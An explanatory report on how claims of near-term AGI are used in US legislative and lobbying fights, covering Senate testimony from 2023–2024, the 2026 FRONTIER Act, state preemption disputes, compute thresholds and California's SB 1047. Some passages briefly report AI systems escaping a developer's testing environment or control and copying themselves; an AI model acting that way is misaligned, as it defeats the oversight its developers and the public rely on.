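# Short-timeline claims in legislative and lobbying fights over frontier AI

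## What the claims say and where AI law is made

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States have argued over whether and how to regulate the most capable AI systems, and many of the people advising them have said that human-level AI may be only a few years away. At a Senate hearing on September 17, 2024, for example, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, said that the prospect of AI as smart as people in 10 or 20 years was no longer far off. He then cited a shorter timeline: "one to three years has been the latest prediction, in fact, before this committee." He concluded that Congress had "no time to lose" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

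Others, including companies and officials, have combined the same forecast with talk of a race with China to argue instead for fewer rules, or for one federal rule in place of many state ones. Critics of both camps reply that talk of timelines distracts from harms AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes.

### AGI and the claims about it

Blumenthal's figure of one to three years referred to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as a human across most intellectual work. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board, gave the subcommittee much the same description and warned that the term has no firm definition. METR's *AGI*, an explainer by a research group that measures what AI systems can do, lists several competing definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans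 at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed five levels in 2023 and put ChatGPT on the lowest, "Emerging AGI". Some people use an economic test instead, such as $100 billion in profits. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used a stricter definition in November 2024, describing AGI as something that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

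The choice of definition can move an AGI forecast by years. A system that can do most paid work may well come before one that outperforms the best humans at everything, and on DeepMind's scale the lowest grade of AGI already exists. Two witnesses who both predict AGI in three years can therefore be predicting quite different systems.

A short-timeline claim is a statement that AGI, or a named dangerous capability, is likely or plausible within a few years. Some speakers give a date for AGI itself. At the same hearing, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI plausible in "as little as three years". Nobody can settle such a claim before the date comes, and perhaps not even then if the speaker defined the term loosely.

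Other claims predict when AI will gain a single dangerous capability, such as a chatbot being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon within two years. These claims are easier to settle because evaluators can run trials on each new model. They also don't require a view on AGI, because a model could be excellent at teaching virology and still be very bad at running a business.

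Lawmakers also hear that the capability already exists. Saunders told them that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment in support of a federal bill, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Lawmakers can check a claim about the present immediately, but they still have to judge how much it proves, because a system that can help experts plan may be far from able to help a novice build such a threat.

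### How soon forecasters expect it

Forecasts of AGI published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The shortest, "AGI 2027", is the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that it comes with no definition, so it is unclear how anyone could mark it right or wrong. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026),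 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for it (the date he thinks as likely to be too early as too late) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median year of 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel sets a high bar for AGI; according to Lee, AI must outdo a professional in the top tenth in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That probably explains some of the gap but not twenty years of it, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had already found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning of. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't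 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) had missed by more, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. That record is a reason to give the panel's caution less weight, although 18 months is a short test for a forecast that runs to 2050.

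### What follows from a near date

A forecast such as "AGI may come within three years" supports a policy recommendation only when combined with premises about how dangerous AGI would be, what rivals will do, and whether rules would help. People who agree on the date disagree on these premises, so they end up on opposite sides of a bill.

Saunders added that AGI could cause catastrophic harm and that companies would not prepare in time without outside testing, so he wanted legislation soon. The US–China commission also cited competition with a rival, and its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis thinks people should understand the technology better before they write rules for it, since "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".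 The article also cites a report that he had warned a summit in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. The two positions are compatible if he thinks good standards are already within reach, but then the dispute is over which rules are wrong, and his date for AGI does not help settle it.

People on both sides of the debate over preempting state AI laws also appeal to speed without giving a date for AGI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that a patchwork of state laws would disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued against a proposal to override state AI laws for three years because he worried that states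 could not respond to new risks in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

| Premise added to "AI is moving very fast" | Conclusion | Who has argued this way |
|---|---|---|
| It could do catastrophic harm, and outside testing lowers the risk | Regulate now | Saunders |
| A rival will get there first if the US slows down | Do not slow down; spend more | US–China commission |
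| Nobody yet knows enough to write good rules | Wait | Hassabis |
| Differing state laws would hold developers back | Have one national rule | Huddleston |
| New risks will appear before Congress can act | Leave states free to act | Fiefia |

Not every rule depends on the claim that powerful AI is near. Toner told the senators that she did not know how long there was to prepare. She proposed measures such as transparency requirements, third-party audits and whistleblower protection, arguing that they would help if powerful AI came soon and would help with other AI problems if it did not. This argument is more durable than one that depends on a particular year, because it still holds if that year passes uneventfully. However, it supports only fairly modest measures, and someone who wants the government to halt a training run has to say something about how close the danger is.

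A very short timeline is also a problem for people who want legislation, because a law may take effect too late. The main federal bill of 2026 would give the largest developers a year from enactment to publish their safety plans. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, that duty would begin in mid-2028, when Hassabis thinks AGI may be arriving.

### Who makes the rules

A federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives and the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. Most of the work happens in committees, which hold hearings where invited witnesses testify, often under oath. Hearings put claims on the record and give members something to cite when they draft a bill, but they don't change the law themselves. Blumenthal used his hearing to promote a framework he had written with the Republican Josh Hawley, which included licences for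 developers of high-risk AI. Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* appeared in June 2025, and the states were still filling the gap in December 2026.

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governors can sign or veto bills, so lobbyists appeal to them too. In May 2026 the association asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have made large AI developers publish safety plans. After it passed a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate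 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The federal government can also displace state law through preemption, which rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly, in a statute, or by implication, where a state law conflicts with a federal one or intrudes on a field that federal law already fills (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. Supporters of preemption want uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, and they think voters have more influence over a state legislature than over the federal government.

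How much state law a bill leaves in place matters more than whether it preempts. Under floor preemption, according to a Duke University guide (2022), federal law sets a minimum and states may be stricter. Under ceiling preemption, they may not. A moratorium goes further by barring states from making or enforcing certain AI laws for a fixed period, whether or not Congress has put anything in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium in July 2025.

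Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The original bill would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the state laws it was aimed at, in California, New York and Illinois. In November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stand. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

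Presidents can act without Congress by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue an order quickly, and a successor can cancel it as quickly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. These measures put pressure on states, but the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or a legislature repeals them. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to "eliminate" state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

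Money enters AI lawmaking through lobbying and elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to help or defeat candidates, as long as it does not give to their campaigns or coordinate its spending with them. A legislator who sponsors an AI bill may therefore face a well-funded advertising campaign at the next election from people who never testified on the bill.

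### Why the bills count operations

A statute has to say whom it covers, and a court could not apply a test like "a company close to AGI." Most bills on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore set a compute threshold, so that legal duties begin once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The usual figure in American bills is 10^26. At its rated speed, one A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Ten thousand of them would need roughly a year to reach that threshold.

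Heim and Koessler give the best case for compute thresholds. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model and so, roughly, a more dangerous one. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test for dangerous capabilities only once it has a model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also verify the compute figure. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that the burden is limited, since only a few companies can train at that scale, and only once or twice a year. Heim and Koessler want the threshold used only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10^26 operations in much the same way, to trigger reports to the government. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold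 at 10^25.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold, defining a frontier model as one above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. Heavier duties fall on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the heaviest fall on those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. None of these definitions mentions AGI or a year. Some defence bills do mention AGI, including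 one in the U.S. Senate that would have a Pentagon steering committee study the path to AGI and how adversaries might use it.

A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models trained with more than 10^26 operations at two in April 2025 and projected 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. A law written for a handful of models could soon cover dozens. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) worries that a law could also miss models as capable as the larger ones it covers. Developers can now get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and in his illustration, a capability that once took 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24.

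The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these problems. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but not lower it. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move such a threshold in either direction. They think better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can then train an equally dangerous model with less compute.

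## Former insiders and scientists before the Senate, 2023 and 2024

At three hearings between May 2023 and September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned ten people who had built, studied or overseen AI systems. The AGI timelines they gave or reported ranged from one to fifty years. Witnesses' timelines were a poor guide to how much regulation they wanted.

### Altman's licensing proposal, May 2023

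Blumenthal opened the hearing on May 16, 2023 by playing a software clone of his voice, made from his floor speeches, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

The first witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. A licensing requirement goes further than a duty to publish safety plans, because a developer without a licence may not proceed. Altman gave no date for AGI in his opening statement, and the proposal did not depend on one, because the duty would begin when a model became capable enough.

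But Altman's proposal had a practical gap, because the licence would have covered development as well as release. Developers can test a model's capabilities only once it exists, as Heim and Koessler point out in their case for compute thresholds, so a regulator would have had to decide who needed a licence before there was anything to test. Altman later changed his position on rules of this kind.

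Blumenthal then read out Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested he might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs, saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, remarked that Altman had still not told them his worst fear. At the 2024 hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal recalled that Altman's worst fear was AI causing significant harm to the world.

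Marcus had the longest timeline of any witness. He said AGI was not close, citing current systems' weaknesses in areas such as planning and reasoning. In passing, while answering a question about employment, he put it at "maybe let's say it's 50 years". Yet he wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial, and perhaps an international safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. He based his case on what chatbots had already done. One had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Another had coached a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man.

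Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed regulating the technology itself. Under what she called "precision regulation", Congress would write rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for those that put people most at risk. Companies would tell consumers when they were dealing with a machine, and would test high-risk systems for bias. Her disagreement with Altman was about whether a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. If it can, rules about uses come too late. Altman also called GPT-4 a tool, but he wanted the licence for more powerful models. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) reported in a memorandum that day that the witnesses had advocated licensing and transparency requirements, a description that fits Altman's opening statement better than Montgomery's.

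### Amodei's two to three years, July 2023

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company, made the most specific forecast of the three hearings on July 25, 2023, and it concerned biology. In the hearing record, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he sorted risks by when he expected them. He said bias, privacy problems and misinformation had already arrived, misuse of systems that had become good at science would come next, and autonomous models that might threaten humanity would come last. He spent most of his statement on misuse.

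Amodei argued that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps keep people safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the missing knowledge, and had found that current tools could fill in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026, suggested "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all of them, so that many more people could carry out large attacks. When Hawley asked for final recommendations, Amodei told Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

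Amodei's claim depends mostly on the extrapolation, which assumes that models would keep improving at about the same rate and that attackers mainly lacked knowledge, although someone would still have to do the laboratory work. He told the senators what Anthropic had concluded without describing the tests or the scores, so they could not judge the extrapolation's starting point. He added that the officials he had briefed all found the results disquieting, but their reaction does little to verify them. Still, he had named a capability and a period, so evaluators could later test models for it.

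He asked for three things. The United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from chipmaking equipment to the models on company servers. New models should have to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and by national security experts in government. And Congress should fund research on testing, because without good measurements the rest would be "a rubber stamp". He thought the measures supported one another, since control of the supply chain would let the country impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, so long as it happened fast. He also noticed that his dates did not fit his first request very well, since moving chip production to the United States would probably take five to seven years.

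Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, gave a range for when human-level AI might arrive. He and many other researchers had thought it was decades or even centuries away, but after ChatGPT and similar systems surprised them, they believed it could come "within a few years or decades". When researchers who built the field change their minds like this, it is evidence that progress has beaten expectations, but it does little to narrow the date. Bengio's policy argument used only the near end of his range. He worried that human-level AI could arrive within five years because society would need longer than that to prepare.

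He wanted licences for people and organisations, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted spending on safety research comparable to spending on AI capabilities, and several secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to work on defences against "rogue" AI. He said good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but did not show the senators how he had reached that figure.

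The third witness, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon" but gave no date. He thought language models were a piece of the puzzle, though nobody yet knew how they fitted in. His testimony was mostly about incentives. He valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, and had seen figures of about $10 billion a month going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No government agency could match that, so he wanted a rule that would redirect the companies' own money by giving them a strong reason to understand what they were selling. If a system broke into other computers, copied itself or helped terrorists build a biological weapon, its developer would have to withdraw it until it could show that the system would never do so again.

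A recall doesn't require a forecast, but it comes only after a violation, which is a serious drawback if the violation causes a pandemic. Amodei wanted testing first, with recalls for cases where the tests turned out to be wrong.

Blumenthal had read the written statements beforehand, and in his opening remarks he said that a number of the witnesses "put the timeline at 2 years" for the worst biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. Later he gave a similar timeline for superhuman AI, saying "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" and that it was perhaps "just a couple of years away". None of the three witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had said so in an opening statement. Amodei replied that two to three years was his estimate for the biological risks, and that truly autonomous models would take longer, though maybe not much longer. Bengio said it could be a few years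 or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict", and Russell talked about research funding.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, compared the forecast with a delay Russell had described to her. He said he had spent three years negotiating with a large social media platform for access to data before the company backed out. "We don't really have 3 years to spare on AI, it sounds like," she said, and Russell agreed.

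### Saunders and the "Right to Warn" letter

By September 17, 2024, senators were hearing from former employees of AI companies. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) claimed that AGI was plausible in "as little as three years," based partly on o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He had spent years in high school training for an international computer science competition. He said OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, and had outperformed him in an area close to his own job.

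He conceded that "significant gaps" remained. Those gaps matter because he was using OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work. Programming contests consist of short problems with answers that a computer can check. Winning one is good evidence of fast progress in programming, but much weaker evidence of progress in other paid work.

When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders said he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. He thought it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. The 10% refers to a dangerous system rather than to AGI as such, but it suggests that three years was the early end of his range, not his best guess. Someone who accepts the figure has ample reason to want precautions, even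 without expecting AGI in three years.

Saunders also said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said the team that was supposed to work out how to control systems smarter than their supervisors no longer existed. He asked for outside testing before and after release, with the results shared, and for an independent oversight body, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. Under questioning he added that Congress could write requirements in advance and apply them only once tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability. His three-year timeline would then matter less, because the requirements would take effect later if progress were slow.

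He attached to his testimony *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter he had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. The signatories gave no date for AGI; their concern was who had the information to judge the risks. They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how risky they are, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees could disclose it, they argued, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much because it protects people who report illegal acts, and taking many of the risks in question was not yet illegal.

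The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money an employee has earned
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let employees voice concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

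Saunders told the senators from first-hand experience that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed it, and that those who refused would lose their equity. He wanted Congress to create a government contact point for whistleblowers and legal protection that covered suspected harm to society as well as suspected crimes. The letter is also relevant to timelines, because insiders may have better grounds than outsiders for expecting AGI soon, and lawmakers can examine those grounds only if insiders are free to describe them.

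### Toner's case for acting without a date

In *Written testimony*, Toner (2024) wrote that people in policy circles tended to treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, while inside the companies it was "an entirely serious goal". She reported that many of those involved thought they could reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three.

Toner had sat on OpenAI's board for two and a half years and knew many researchers, so she was well placed to report what they believed. As evidence that they meant it, she cited the billions of dollars and the thousands of talented people that companies had committed. That is a fair answer to the charge that the forecasts were marketing, but it doesn't show that they are right, and people who have staked their careers on a project may well overrate its chances. Toner did not claim that the forecasts were right. She declined to give a date and wrote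 that she did not know how hard the systems would be to control. Her own position was that human-level AI within a decade or two was "a real possibility" and called for significant preparation now, even if the shortest estimates proved wrong.

She also told the senators that there was no agreed method for measuring progress towards AGI or for judging what risks a model posed. She called existing safety techniques "bandaids" and expected them to fail as systems got smarter. Companies were under great pressure to beat their competitors, she said, and some did only as much safety work as their launch dates allowed. As an example, she cited public reporting that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the joint board it had set up with OpenAI to approve releases.

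AI companies often replied that the science was too young for regulation. Toner thought this was backwards, because the state of the science had not stopped them from building and releasing more powerful systems, which already affected hundreds of millions of people.

She then proposed six measures. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose their training data, tests, risk management, internal uses and real-world incidents. The government would fund research into measuring AI and making it safe, support a profession of outside auditors, and hire more technical staff. Congress would protect whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Alongside these measures, Congress would prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce later, "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". She cited "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a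 model reaches a certain capability.

Most of these measures would give the government information or the ability to use it, so they do not depend on a forecast. They would give officials a better chance of anticipating fast progress, and even if progress is slow, officials could use audits and incident reports to deal with faulty or discriminatory systems. If AGI were only a year away, however, the government would have little time to act on what it learned and would have to rely on the stronger oversight, which Congress had yet to design.

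Hawley's questions brought out the same difficulty. He asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. According to Hendrix, Toner said that "it depends entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". If the company's most aggressive predictions were right, she had serious concerns, and if they were wrong she was "somewhat less concerned". Her six measures hold up whichever forecast is correct. Her judgement of whether a particular company is safe enough does not, and a regulator with the power to stop a release would have to make exactly that judgement. (She also told Hawley that people used competition with China as an all-purpose excuse not to regulate.)

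### Harris and Mitchell

David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, made many of the same recommendations without basing them on AGI. He wanted Congress to license AI companies, make them liable for their products and require them to embed hard-to-remove marks in AI-generated content. He said voluntary promises did not work. Several companies had signed principles against the use of child sexual abuse material in AI, yet a well-known image generator, trained on thousands of such images, had stayed online until a few weeks before the hearing, and copies were still available.

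When Blumenthal asked when AGI might arrive, Harris said that the answer "might not be that important for you". Harris had attended Russell's conferences with hundreds of computer scientists trying to prevent AI from wiping out humanity, and had found it hard to decide what he thought of their fears. But he found almost no disagreement on policy, where he and the scientists all wanted liability, licensing and registration.

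His anecdote is encouraging for anyone trying to build a coalition, but people who agree on the word "licensing" may disagree when they draft the terms. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a licence would do. Harris compared it to those of doctors and lawyers, who lose the right to practise if they break a professional code, and said the code for AI should forbid harming people, discriminating against them or giving them harmful advice. A licence meant to prevent people from losing control of AI would need quite different conditions, such as tests for whether a model can copy itself.

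Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked on AI ethics at Google, objected to the question itself, saying she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She understood the idea of a system that did well on many tasks, but thought it was a mistake to call such a system "basically like humans". She said that aiming for AGI might even be "inherently problematic", because developers could more easily test and control a system built for a particular task.

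Her proposals still overlapped with Toner's. She asked for federal research funding, rigorous evaluation, documentation and disclosure, and she supported stronger protection for whistleblowers. At Google she had helped introduce model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. She said companies neglect such work because employees do not get promoted for preventing a disaster when they cannot prove it would have happened, and this reasoning also applies to catastrophic risks.

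### What the senators did with the dates

At the start of the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal cited an estimate of "one to three years." Toner testified that "some" insiders held this view, while "many" said 10 or 20 years. Blumenthal mentioned the longer period too, but based his case for urgency on the shorter one. He had treated Amodei's estimate similarly in 2023, and both times he left out the witness's hedges.

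By the end of the hearing, his argument no longer seemed to depend on a date. He said Harris was "absolutely right" that the answer was not that important, because people were already abusing AI. If somebody told him not to worry for five or ten years, he added, "I wouldn't believe that person anyway." He compared this to preparing for a pandemic, which might come in a hundred years or in five. The comparison supports preparing early under uncertainty, but it also means that no forecast, however long, could have persuaded him to wait.

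He argued more consistently from the example of social media, saying at all three hearings that Congress had acted too late on it and must not repeat the mistake. Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and he most feared a world in which a few corporations controlled AI.

The framework that the two senators put forward in 2023 reflected these concerns. Blumenthal was already listing possible parts of it at the July hearing, including licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, testing by independent experts or a new government body, limits on uses in elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency about AI models. As he described it in 2024, the framework had the following parts:

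- licensing and transparency requirements for developers of high-risk AI
- an independent oversight body with its own expertise, working with other agencies
- rules on watermarking and on disclosing when AI is in use
- liability for companies whose products breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm

None of this depends on AGI being near, although a licensing regime is easier to defend to people who think it is. Saunders and Harris both endorsed the framework, and Toner commended the senators' work on it. But in September 2024 it was still a set of principles. Blumenthal told the witnesses he would not hold them to supporting a bill whose text they had not seen, and hoped to have the text "very, very shortly".

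Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, had warned in May 2023 that the Senate was designed to slow things down. Congress has enacted neither the licensing regime nor the oversight body. Amodei, Bengio and Russell all supported outside audits and incident reporting in July 2023, and the FRONTIER Act included both three years later.

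## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

When Saunders and Toner testified in September 2024, California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. By late August, after a summer of lobbying and heavy amendment, it had passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate again by a narrower 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

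### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California State Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year from 2027.

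The duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

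Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full one to the state attorney general on request. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

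SB 1047 would have required much more than publishing a safety plan. A company that honestly published alarming test results and released the model anyway could have broken the law. But the bill would not have required an official to approve a release, unlike the licence that Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023.

The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It would have barred them from punishing employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about concerns over critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

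For a first violation, the attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, up to 30%. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court at any time to order a company to comply. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies.

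### The August amendments

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23 that it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. Legislators made many of them in mid-August.

| Subject | Before August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophe | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
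| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, issuing guidance that developers had to consider | No division; an existing agency issues guidance and sets rules for auditors, and a nine-member board approves changes to the thresholds |
| Lawsuits before any harm | Large penalties possible | Penalties need harm or an imminent threat; court orders remain possible |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
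| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days |

Wiener told KQED in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, since California faced a huge budget deficit. He also said he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak. KQED reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That overstates the change, because courts could still issue orders before any harm occurred.

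Supporters and critics of the bill disagreed about what the old enforcement rules allowed. According to Goldman, Wiener insisted in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety work and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic told the committee later that month that the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred. The amendments removed a substantial power if Anthropic was right, but mostly clarified the text if Wiener was.

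### Arguing from what the next models could do

The bill's supporters mostly based their case on dangerous capabilities they expected AI to have soon. On August 7, Bengio and Russell, who had both testified in Washington the year before, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they saw "a real possibility" that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades" if nobody took precautions, though they conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. They also predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look like a worse mistake within a year, once companies released the next generation of models.

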